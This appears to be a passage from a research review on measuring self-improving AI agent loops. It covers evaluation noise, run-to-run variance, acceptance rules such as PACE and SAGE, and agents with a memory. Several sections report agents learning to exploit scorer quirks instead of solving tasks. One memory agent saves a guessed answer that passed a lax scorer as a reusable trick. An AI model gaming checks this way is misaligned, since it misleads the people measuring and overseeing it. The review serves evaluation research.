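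Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that a ban on regressions filters out narrow shortcuts, because a change that helps a new task without harming old ones is probably a general one. They present this as an interpretation, and their experiment can't test it because the optimizers also differ in what they may edit. Running RELAI-VCL with the ban switched off would have isolated its effect. Each optimizer also ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. RELAI-VCL's final lead over the unoptimized agent, 34 attempts to 25, is probably real on these tasks, but its final lead over GEPA is not reliable. The comparison also left out parallel sampling, although 200 attempts on 12 tasks would have allowed nearly 17 tries at each.

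### How often researchers run these controls

Few studies use both of Wang and colleagues' controls. Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that rewrite their own configuration or code for recommending and ranking items. They found no comparison of any system's loop with random search on the same budget, or with repeated rewrites of the original version. They also found no report of how much results varied between repeated runs on a sealed test set.

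*Try Before You Evolve* (2026), a newer recommender study, partly addresses this. It gives five methods an hour of GPU time each and scores the results once on sealed test data. The method closest to a naive baseline takes the first valid edit from each batch of three and fully trains the recommender with it, without a trial. The study calculates the interval for its 8.7% lead over one rival by resampling 9,716 test users, so the interval accounts for the choice of users but not for the run-to-run variance of the search.

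The 27 systems come from one field, but practice in a wider set of studies is only slightly better. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. By their count, 60% evaluated the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and 22% scored the results of two or more complete reruns of the loop. The shares were lower, 45% and 14%, in a random sample that a human reader coded independently.

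Matched budgets are even rarer in the 26 studies that make the most ambitious claim. These studies claim that the improvement procedure itself got better, which is different from producing a better agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng argue that testing this requires giving an earlier and a later version of the procedure the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they produce. Four of the 26 studies did this.

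## Scoring every accepted change again

A search can record repeated gains while the agent hardly improves, because every accepted score is partly luck. Scoring the accepted versions again, enough times to average out the luck, shows how much of the rise was real. Zeng and colleagues did this for searches on Terminal-Bench, in a study where they repeated every search at least eight times. The study covered seven methods, six frozen models and four benchmarks, with a total of 1,030 searches and over 2.1 million test attempts.

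Four of the methods change only text that the agent reads, such as its prompt, a skill document or a store of notes from past tasks. The other three can change more of the scaffold, including tool descriptions or code. Besides Terminal-Bench, the benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated text world), SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) and OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins).

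Zeng and colleagues define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that most improvements available in a search are smaller than this.

### Measuring the two variances

Separating evaluation noise from run-to-run variance takes two layers of repetition. The experimenters run the whole search several times and then score each finished agent $M$ times on held-out tasks. The scores of one agent differ only through evaluation noise, so the average variance within agents estimates $\sigma^2$. The averages of different agents differ partly because the agents are not equally good and partly because some noise remains in each average. Subtracting that remainder gives the run-to-run variance:

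$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2_{\text{averages}} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{M}$$

Suppose eight searches produce eight agents, each scored eight times, and $\sigma$ is 4 points. The noise in each average has variance 16/8 = 2. If the eight averages have a variance of 6, then $\tau^2$ is 6 − 2 = 4, and the agents' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points.

In the study, $\sigma$ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on the three cheaper benchmarks and as high as 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The run-to-run variation, $\tau$, ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. It was highest for Meta-Harness on OfficeQA with GPT-5.4 nano, where the method gained 3.8 points on average. With that much variation between searches, you can learn almost nothing about the method from a single search.

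The formula for the number of searches per method, given in the first section, needs one change when every finished agent gets $M$ scorings: $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2/M$. At the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, it comes to

$$N \approx \frac{15.7}{\Delta^2}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right)$$

On Terminal-Bench, the scores of searches that were each scored once had a typical standard deviation of 4.1 points. Detecting the median published margin of 3.4 points therefore takes 15.7 × 4.1² / 3.4², or about 23 searches per method. On SpreadsheetBench the standard deviation was just over 1.7 points, so the same calculation gives a little over 4 searches, which rounds up to 5.

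| Benchmark | Searches for a 1.2-point margin | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points | For 3.4 points, with many scorings per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The margins of 1.2 and 6.6 points are the lower and upper quartiles of the 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues collected. None of those results came with a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one search. The last column of the table assumes that repeated scoring has removed nearly all the evaluation noise. Repeated scoring helps most on Terminal-Bench, where most of the noise comes from scoring. One search there uses about 43 million tokens, so running 3 searches instead of 23 saves many tokens even after counting those used for the extra scoring.

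Zeng and colleagues also simulated a typical results table, with one search and one scoring per method. The best of the four text methods ranked first 73% of the time on ALFWorld but only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess. The methods' true averages on Terminal-Bench are close together, so a user loses little by picking the wrong one, but the error matters for a claim that one method beats the others.

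The repeated searches also make an earlier result more precise. In the previous section, Agentic Harness Engineering gained nothing on 34 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Zeng and colleagues ran the same method eight times with each of three models and tested it on 53 unseen tasks. The score fell by 4.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 0.8 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and it rose by 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The average change is again 0.0, but the standard error is now about 1 point, so an average gain of 4 points is very unlikely. Two of the individual changes may well be real, since the fall with DeepSeek is about two standard errors and the rise with Terra about three.

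### One hundred skills on ten new tasks

To find out whether proposers write useful changes, Zeng and colleagues tested changes without an acceptance rule. A proposer read 78 recorded attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks and wrote 100 skills. The researchers then tried every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill per task reached 61.8%, compared with an average of 49.2%. Even if all 100 skills had been equally good, the best per task would have appeared to reach 58.4%.

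The 3.4-point difference is the evidence that the skills really differ, but its size depends on a statistical choice. Sixteen attempts give only a rough success rate, so the analysis pulls each rate towards the average for its task. The difference at 100 skills ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 points, depending on how strong a pull the analysis allows. At the low end, the uncertainty bands of the two curves overlap. The main result also held under Terminal-Bench's shorter time limits, where success rates were about ten points lower and the difference was 3.3 points.

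These figures use the best skill for each task, but a loop usually has to produce one skill for all tasks. The evidence that such a skill can do well is weaker. The best single skill scored 57.5% over the ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average of the pool. Zeng and colleagues present this as proof that widely useful skills exist, but they don't compare it with the lead that luck would produce among equally good skills. With 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equal skills would finish about 10 points above the average if the tasks were as noisy as coin flips, and about 5 points above if they were as noisy as the 53 Terminal-Bench test tasks in the rest of the study. The observed lead is between these two, so luck could explain most of it. Running the winner another 160 times would have shown whether the lead was luck, and would have added only 1% to the size of the experiment.

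The run-to-run variances suggest that the differences between skills are mostly small. If proposers wrote some very good and some very bad changes, and loops chose among them almost at random, independent searches should end with agents of very different quality. On the 53 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, quality mostly varied little, with $\tau$ at 1.5 points or less in 11 of the 12 combinations of a text method and a model. ReasoningBank keeps every note it writes, so every search leaves the agent with a different collection, yet its estimates of $\tau$ were 0, 1.3 and 0 points. The proposals may therefore limit improvement as much as the choice between them does. The two explanations are hard to separate because small improvements are harder to detect.

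### Choosing from a single attempt

Zeng and colleagues used a second pool of 100 skills to test the selection step itself. They ran each skill at least eight times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selector used only the first attempt, except the rules taken from existing methods, which used the first two. The researchers estimated each skill's true quality from the remaining attempts.

Choosing by the result of one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, give or take 1.9 points. The acceptance rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two of the text methods, each did so 48.6% of the time. Language model judges, which read the full record of an attempt without knowing whether it had passed, were right 49.0% of the time when comparing two records and 45.4% when grading one at a time. Even after examining all 100 skills, every selector chose a worse skill than a perfect selector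 would find among fewer than five.

This result sounds worse than it is, because the selectors worked on one task at a time. Suppose that one skill succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and a worse one with probability $q$. Choosing whichever passes, and flipping a coin when both pass or both fail, picks the better skill with probability

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

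A skill that is truly 10 points better therefore wins only 55% of the time, and one that is 3 points better wins 51.5%. No method could do well on such slight evidence. The measure also pulls results towards 50%, because the "true" quality is itself an estimate from as few as seven further attempts.

A real loop scores each candidate on a whole set of tasks, and in these Terminal-Bench searches the set had 18. If those tasks were about as noisy as the test tasks, one score had a standard deviation of about 7 points. A candidate that is truly 5 points better would then outscore its rival about 70% of the time, and one that is 2 points better would do so about 58% of the time. So selection in a loop is probably better than a coin flip, but not by enough to keep small gains reliably.

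Zeng and colleagues estimate that only 30.5% of the skills in this pool were worse than the unmodified agent, so accepting skills blindly should help more often than it hurts. That does not fit well with the idea that random choices cancel each other out. Real loops on the same benchmark gained almost nothing, so their proposals may have been worse than the skills in this pool, or the unmodified agent may have scored low by chance in its 12 attempts per task.

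### In-loop gains after re-scoring

For the third test, Zeng and colleagues went back to finished Terminal-Bench searches by GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, eight for each method with each of two models. They recovered all 119 versions that the loops had kept and scored each one about eight times on the same 18 tasks. The loops had scored each version once.

By the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. Rescoring gave changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The difference can come from luck in the original scores but not from overfitting to the tasks, since both scorings used the same ones. With 18 tasks, one task is worth 5.6 points, so the recorded gain amounts to one or two tasks. SkillOpt-Lite ran for three rounds on this benchmark, so it had four scores to choose from, counting the starting version's. The best of four equally good versions would appear about 7 points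 better than the first, which is very close to what the loops recorded.

The re-scored versions also diverged in quality. All the searches started from the same agent, but by the last round the standard deviation of true quality between searches ($\tau$) was 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to accumulated selection errors. These figures come from the 18 tasks that the searches used for selection. On the 53 unseen tasks, $\tau$ was at most 1.5 points in three of the four groups, so much of the divergence was probably specific to the selection tasks.

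The most direct test of the hypothesis is to change only the scoring. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite for up to eight rounds and scored every candidate 16 times instead of once. The average final score on test tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single scorings, an ordinary candidate sometimes got a lucky score of around 80%, which no later candidate could beat, and the search stalled within four rounds. The proposer was the same in both cases, so part of the plateau in these searches came from the acceptance rule.

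The gap between the averages is a little over two standard errors, judging by how far the best searches were above them, so it is probably real. Getting it took 16 times as many validation attempts per candidate. Zeng and colleagues don't report what the version with fewer attempts per candidate would have achieved with the same total number of attempts, for example by running many more independent searches and one careful comparison at the end. Some loops repeat the scoring only for certain decisions. In *DarwinX*, another system that evolves scaffolds, a candidate with a limited risk of regressions may become a parent, but promotion requires a good average over repeated scorings.

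### Gains that one sentence reproduces

Small gains can disappear in noise, but on several benchmarks methods report improvements of 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could produce. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. They went through the evolved texts instruction by instruction, wrote one rule capturing what seemed most responsible for the gain, and added it to the original agent. Among the 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, that rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

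Most of the rules helped the agent satisfy a quirk of the scoring program. SpreadsheetBench's released scorer, for example, didn't calculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. Agents that wrote a correct formula instead of typing in the finished number failed. Zeng and colleagues then repaired the scoring, either by restoring the official procedure or by accepting correct answers in other formats, and scored the same texts again. Across the repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points.

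| Benchmark | What the released scoring favoured | Gain with released scoring | Gain from one added rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | A bare integer without formatting | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Typed-in values instead of formulas | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | An option that was right whenever it appeared | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | A bare value without units | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
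| DocVQA | The exact words printed in the document | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | The shortest exact answer | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | A short answer in the reference wording | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

On AIME 2025, the original agent scored 11.5% and the evolved one 51.0%. Someone who saw only those scores might have taken 51% for the model's limit. With the scoring repaired, the original agent got 80.3%, so the model had been solving most of the problems even before the agent evolved.

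The correct answer to each LiveMathematicianBench question is the strongest provable statement among five options. In 85 of the 177 questions, one option states that another option is correct but a stronger result is provable, and that option is the right answer in all 85. When given one sentence pointing this out, Luna chose the option on only 27% of the questions where it was correct. The evolved text gave a reason and repeated the advice just before the final answer, which raised this to 92%. The search had found a real improvement in how to instruct this model, but the instruction had nothing to do with mathematics.

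A few gains survived. On HotpotQA, where questions require several articles, the evolved prompts kept 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because they found more of the right articles. HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, had no flaw to repair. A single rule recovered only about 40% of the gain there for two of the three models, so the search seems to have combined several useful strategies.

The audit has weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule after reading the evolved texts, so the test shows that one sentence is enough but does not show that a person would have thought of it beforehand. Where the repair grades answers by meaning, it relies on two of the three language models under test. Also, a user whose software accepts only bare integers would value an agent that learned to supply them. But a single instruction of this kind produces one large step and then a plateau, which is poor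 evidence that a loop can keep finding improvements.

Searches on SpreadsheetBench found a large gain more reliably than a small one. Under the released scoring, writing values instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with GPT-5.4 nano produced agents that did this. After the repair, the same habit still added about 6 points, because the recalculation program couldn't handle some formulas. That is a difference of two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, and only 2 of 12 new searches ended with an agent that had the habit. The new searches used other models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the hypothesis predicts this pattern.

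ALFWorld was the study's clearest example of a limit set by the search space. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the text methods raised the agent's score from 65.0% to at most 76.5%. Two methods that could edit code, Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, reached 97.1% and 98.5%. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and no prompt could change that. One search gained 29 points by changing only this setting. HarnessLens, which can edit instructions and tool descriptions but not code, gained nothing with the same model. The text methods plateaued because of what they could edit, not because of the model or noise, so more careful scoring would not have raised their results.

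### Searches with exact scores

Zeng and colleagues tested selection only on Terminal-Bench and ran both pools of skills with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also leave open whether their hypothesis applies to program search with exact scores, as on the mathematical bounds. Gains accumulate in that kind of search. On circle packing, a loop can keep an improvement in the fourth decimal place, because a higher score always means a better packing. Picking the best of three flight-delay programs also worked, because evaluation noise was tiny.

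Exact scoring fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause. Program searches also use little compute to test each candidate, so they try many more, and a failed program often returns an error message that helps with the next attempt. Removing noise also leaves other causes of a plateau in place, since every method stopped at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality even though the scores had no noise.

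Large, lasting gains also occur with noisy scores when the starting scaffold is poor. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an agent that could only overwrite whole files, and its 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was several times the noise. The ALFWorld history setting is similar. Zeng and colleagues' hypothesis is consistent with this, since it concerns only improvements too small for the evaluation to detect. It is harder to know how many large improvements remain once the obvious faults are fixed. On Terminal-Bench, where the starting agent was already reasonable, the best text method gained 1.0 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.6 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

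### Model judges that helped

SIFT, the coding-agent search described earlier, is guided partly by a language model's comparisons between agents, and Fu and colleagues report that it beats searches without such comparisons. In Zeng and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, judges did no better than chance. Both results can be right because the judges did different jobs.

The judge in SIFT reads the code of two agents and never sees an attempt at a task, so what it reads doesn't vary by chance as a record of one attempt does. The SIFT judge was also stronger than the model doing the tasks, whereas Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles. The candidates probably differed more in SIFT too, since it began with agents that solved 14% or 20% of the Polyglot exercises and had many obvious faults to fix.

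SIFT also pools up to ten comparisons for each new agent. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of ten comparisons is right about 73% of the time. Pooling doesn't help a judge that is right only 49% of the time. The mistakes may well not be independent, because one model reading the same code ten times is likely to repeat a mistake, even against different opponents.

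A bad judgement does less harm in SIFT, because benchmark scores on a fixed set of 50 tasks count alongside the comparisons. Fu and colleagues fixed the set because agents given easier tasks by chance would otherwise look better. A judge only slightly better than random could speed up this kind of search, though it would be a poor basis for accepting changes.

The judge's apparent benefit is close to the smallest difference the scores can detect. The one search without the judge finished only five tasks out of 225 behind the weakest of the four searches with it. A direct test would take pairs of agents from the archive, score each agent many times, and count how often the judge prefers the better one. Sorting the pairs by the size of the true gap would show how small the gap can get before the judge stops being useful.

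Judges may also do better with finished answers than with agents. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, 2026) reports that a model's preferences between pairs of solutions were a strong signal for improving them, even though no correct answers were available during the search. A judge can examine a solution in full, but a skill is good only if it changes what an agent does over many attempts, which is much harder to foresee by reading it.

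Measuring what the agent does during each attempt also gives more information than the result alone. Zeng and colleagues counted how often an agent ran its checks in a way that let it see any failure. This measure was 13 to 57 times less noisy than pass or fail. A related measure, how often an agent runs a test after editing a file, revealed changes in behaviour that did not show up in the pass rate. They recommend such measures for diagnosis only, because an agent that checks its work more often does not necessarily solve more tasks.

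### Noise and task order in agents with a memory

Some self-improving agents have no separate search phase. They write notes after each task in a stream and read them during later tasks, so an early accident can affect everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such methods on three benchmarks in which an agent operates websites. Agent Workflow Memory records step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank records more general lessons from successes and failures. They used GPT-5-mini to do the tasks and write the notes, and they ran each experiment three times.

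Across 12 groups of tasks and two methods, the standard deviation between runs was higher with a memory than without in 17 of 24 cases. The largest gap between the best and worst run was 10.4 points with a memory and 6.7 points without.

The increase in variance is less certain than the count suggests. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and both methods share one baseline per group. In one group of administration tasks, the three baseline runs happened to have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so both methods seemed to multiply the variance several times over. When Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment on one benchmark with other models, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with gpt-oss-120b and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce. But single runs were unreliable with all three models. The best and worst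 runs differed by 9.4 points on one group of tasks with Gemini and by 13.2 points on another with gpt-oss-120b.

More runs didn't make the average gain statistically significant at the usual 5% level either. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate from 54.8% to 56.3% over three runs. Over six runs, the gain was 1.4 points. The original study of ReasoningBank had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of these tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini with a newer scaffold scored 55.3% on the same 684 tasks without any memory, so it may already be able to do some of what the memory used to help with.

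The order of the tasks mattered much more than the choice between three and six runs. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the task groups that Ye and colleagues plotted, the pass rate of the agent without a memory fell from about 75% to below 40% after some 150 tasks. An agent's pass rate would fall over time in this order even if the agent were learning, so the only fair comparison is with an agent without a memory on the same tasks.

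The easy start also seems to help the memory. Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks into two random orders and ran each order three times.

| WebArena, all 812 tasks | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The agent without a memory scored 54.8%. ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points therefore became an average loss of 4.5, and Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse. These losses are too large and too consistent to be noise. With gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shuffling again pushed ReasoningBank below the baseline on WebArena, by 3.6 points and about 1 point respectively. But on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires the agent to interpret images, ReasoningBank stayed above the baseline, by 0.7 points in the default order and by 1.1 and 1.5 points in the shuffled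 ones.

The stored notes show several ways a bad lesson spreads. On one map task, the directions page failed to load, so the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance. The answer passed because the scorer checked only for the word "yes", and the agent saved the trick for later use. The agent used such notes more often the earlier it had saved them. In another case, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The scorer marked this wrong because it didn't match "0", and the agent wrote a note advising a search for purchases under other accounts.

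Neither method tests a note before storing it, so a faulty selection step can't explain the losses. Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes the notes more information: the scoring criteria, any errors from the website, and a warning against strategies that the environment doesn't support. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and held steady in the default order. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than with no memory. Ye and colleagues had supplied the true outcome of every task from the start, so unreliable feedback about success can explain the remaining loss only where the scorer itself was wrong.

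## Rules for accepting a change

The two memory methods in the last section keep every note without testing it. Most other loops test a change and keep it if the score went up. That rule has two versions, which differ in where the current best gets its score and fail in opposite ways.

### Stored scores and fresh scores

In one version, the loop stores the score the current best had when it was accepted. As the first section showed, a lucky stored score blocks real gains. If the current best truly solves 50% of tasks but scored 35 out of 60 (58%), a candidate that truly solves 54% beats that score only about 21% of the time (27% by the normal approximation, which ignores that scores move in whole tasks).

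In the other version, the loop scores both the current best and the candidate again in every round. A lucky score affects only one comparison, but the loop accepts many useless or harmful changes. The table gives the chance that the loop accepts a candidate after testing on 60 tasks, when the current best truly solves 50% and every task is as noisy as a coin flip.

| Candidate's true rate | Against a stored 35 out of 60 | Against a fresh score of the current best |
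|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2% | 30% |
| 50% | 8% | 46% |
| 54% | 21% | 64% |
| 60% | 55% | 84% |

Comparing candidates with the stored score keeps out nearly all the harmful changes, but also most of the good ones. Any candidate that does pass probably had a lucky score too, so the next one usually faces a higher bar. Using fresh scores lets good changes through more often, but also lets through nearly a third of those that make the agent four points worse. If the proposer writes only changes that make the agent four points better or four points worse, the agent declines on average under fresh scoring once the bad changes outnumber the good ones by a little over two to one.

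A loop stuck on a lucky record and a drifting loop can look alike on a plot of the best score so far. That curve never falls, so a loop with fresh scores can drift sideways or downwards while the curve creeps up on lucky scores and then levels off. A researcher can tell the two apart by counting the changes accepted during the flat stretch, because a drifting loop keeps accepting changes and a stuck one accepts almost none.

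### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies the simple rule to the training of a small language model. A coding agent edits the training code, and each trial takes about five minutes. According to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent commits a change if it improves the validation score and otherwise reverts it. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The small model changes from trial to trial, but nobody retrains the agent, so the loop has the same structure as a scaffold search.

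Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Applying these changes together to a larger model cut its training time by 11%.

The count of 20 is far higher than luck alone should give. By the calculation in the first section, 700 independent draws from one fixed distribution would produce about 7 new bests, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The comparison is rough, though. It treats the starting point as a random draw, but Karpathy had already tuned the model by hand, so blind sampling would probably have beaten it fewer than 7 times. The trials were also not independent, because each one built on the changes already kept. Even random edits can set many records that way, as long as some of them help and the loop keeps those. The count is therefore good evidence that improvements accumulated, but weaker evidence that the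 agent had good ideas.

The count also depends on what "kept" means. Garry's List reports 276 experiments and 29 kept changes for a run on eight graphics processors, or one in ten, compared with one in 35. A stricter threshold, or a second check before a change is counted, would lower the count even if the search were the same.

The result on the larger model is better evidence. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post, says the search model had 12 layers and the larger one 24. The time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The search had not used the larger model to choose changes, so a change that scored well on the small model only by luck had no reason to help on the larger one. But the test covers all 20 changes at once, so it supports only the claim that they help in total, and three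 or four of them could account for the whole gain. How convincing the 11% is also depends on how much the training time varies between runs of unchanged code.

### PACE

*PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), a paper by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), proposes a stricter rule. It treats each decision as a bet on whether the candidate is better than the current best.

The candidate and the current best version attempt the same tasks, so neither can gain from an easier set. PACE ignores ties, where both succeed or both fail. It counts a task as a win if only the candidate succeeds and as a loss if only the current best succeeds.

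PACE keeps a running total, $E$, which works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1 for every new candidate. Each win or loss changes it as follows:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E \times (1 + 0.5) & \text{after a win} \\ E \times (1 - 0.5) & \text{after a loss} \end{cases}$$

$E$ starts at 1. With two wins, a loss and another win, it would go to 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then about 1.69. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current best.

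A candidate with no losses needs eight wins to be accepted, since $1.5^7$ is only 17.1 and $1.5^8$ is 25.6. With one loss it needs 10 wins, with two 11 and with three 13. Each loss adds about 1.7 to the number of wins needed.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. If the candidate is no better than the current best, a win is at most as likely as a loss, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the bet makes no money on average. A gambler who starts with $1 in such a game reaches $20 at most one time in twenty. If he reached it more often, he could stop there and leave with more than $1 on average. So the chance of accepting a useless candidate is at most 5%, no matter how often the loop checks $E$ or when it stops. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it after every task and stops at the first good result.

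ZayxShawn tested the rule on the smallest models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Each agent solved school math problems using an editable prompt. The loop judged every change on the same 40 problems, and an audit on 120 other problems measured the result. In one experiment, no real improvement was available, and the agents sampled their answers at random, as deployed agents do. The table gives averages over three runs.

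| Model size (billion weights) | Changes accepted by the simple rule | Share that were no better | Effect of the simple rule on accuracy | Changes accepted by PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when there was nothing to gain. A loop that compared candidates with a stored score would hardly ever accept that many, because blind sampling takes about 250,000 candidates before the expected number of new bests reaches 13. The loop was therefore almost certainly comparing fresh scores each time. Most of the changes did no harm. The accuracy loss was clearest for the smallest model. For the middle-sized model, it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 7 points) that there may be no real loss.

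In a second experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so the proposer could make a known improvement by removing it. PACE accepted only that removal in each run, and accuracy rose by 57 points for the middle model and 74 for the largest. The simple rule also accepted the removal, along with two or three other changes per run. It reached the same accuracy as PACE with the middle model, but with the largest its gain averaged 54 points and varied much more between runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations with the middle model, because the bet ended early when the evidence was clear.

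A plain paired test on a fixed number of problems did just as well in the second experiment and nearly as well in the first. So most of the benefit seems to come from pairing and requiring strong evidence, not from the betting. ZayxShawn argues that the fixed test does worse when someone chooses the wrong number of problems, but gives no figures for it at other settings.

The evidence for PACE is narrow. One author ran the experiments in a purpose-built loop that edited only prompts, using one family of small models from 2024. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a loop that tests 700 useless candidates could accept up to 35 of them on average without breaking it. That is more than the 20 changes that autoresearch kept.

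### A paired rule on larger models

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a similar rule on newer models. They built it into SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a skill document for a frozen model and normally keeps any edit that raises the validation score. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that an edit newly solves and $\ell$ the number that it breaks. SAGE accepts the edit only if it passes three checks:

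- $w - \lambda\ell$ is above zero, where $\lambda$ is at least 1, so a broken task can count for more than a newly solved one.
- An exact test on the wins and losses finds that chance is an unlikely explanation. With $\lambda = 1$, five wins against three losses fail, since a fair coin does that well 36% of the time, and eight wins against none pass.
- The share of previously solved tasks that the edit breaks stays under a cap.

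Any edit that passes would also have passed the simple rule, so SAGE can only be stricter.

The experiments covered 20 settings, from five benchmarks with four models each. Both rules had the same number of proposed edits and used the same number of tokens. SAGE's final score was higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Pairing and the penalty for broken tasks together accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

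If the two rules were equally good and the settings independent, SAGE would win all 20 about once in a million tries, so the direction of the result is hard to dismiss. The size of the gain is less certain. The largest improvements, 10 to 17 points, came on LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA, two of the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found that nearly all the gains they audited came from quirks in the released scoring. The table of final scores also leaves out the agent's score before any edits, so we can't tell whether SAGE improved the agent or just rejected harmful edits that SkillOpt accepted.

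The measure of harm is also noisy. Wang and colleagues report that edits accepted by the simple rule broke 36.5% of the previously solved LiveMathematicianBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4, and that SAGE cut this to zero. But a task that a model solves only half the time will often go from solved to failed without any edit. Scoring an unchanged skill twice would have shown how much of the 36.5% was noise.

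### Reusing the same tasks

Neither rule accounts for using the same validation tasks to judge every candidate. ZayxShawn traces this problem to two works from 2015, *The Reusable Holdout* by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. Dwork and colleagues studied scientists who choose their next analysis after seeing how the last one did on data held out for checking. Blum and Hardt studied machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see a score for each.

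Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no skill. The attacker submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 60 yes-or-no questions, and about 45 of the sets score above half. The attacker then answers each question with the majority vote of those 45. Each of them was right about 56% of the time on these questions, and the vote adds up their small advantages over chance. The combined answers score about 78% on the same 60 questions but would score about 50% on 60 new ones.

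Scoring everything again does not expose this, because the same answers would score 78% every time. The loop has learned only about the 60 questions. The same thing can happen without cheating when a proposer reads which tasks failed and writes the next change to fix them. This also undermines the reasoning behind PACE, because the bet is fair only if a useless change is as likely to lose as to win on each task. A change written to fix those tasks may win on them without being better elsewhere.

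*The Ladder* proposes publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again, and so learns little from small random differences. For self-improving agents, ZayxShawn finds drawbacks in three other approaches. A larger validation set only delays the problem, a correction for the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance, and new tasks for every round require more questions with known answers than most teams have.

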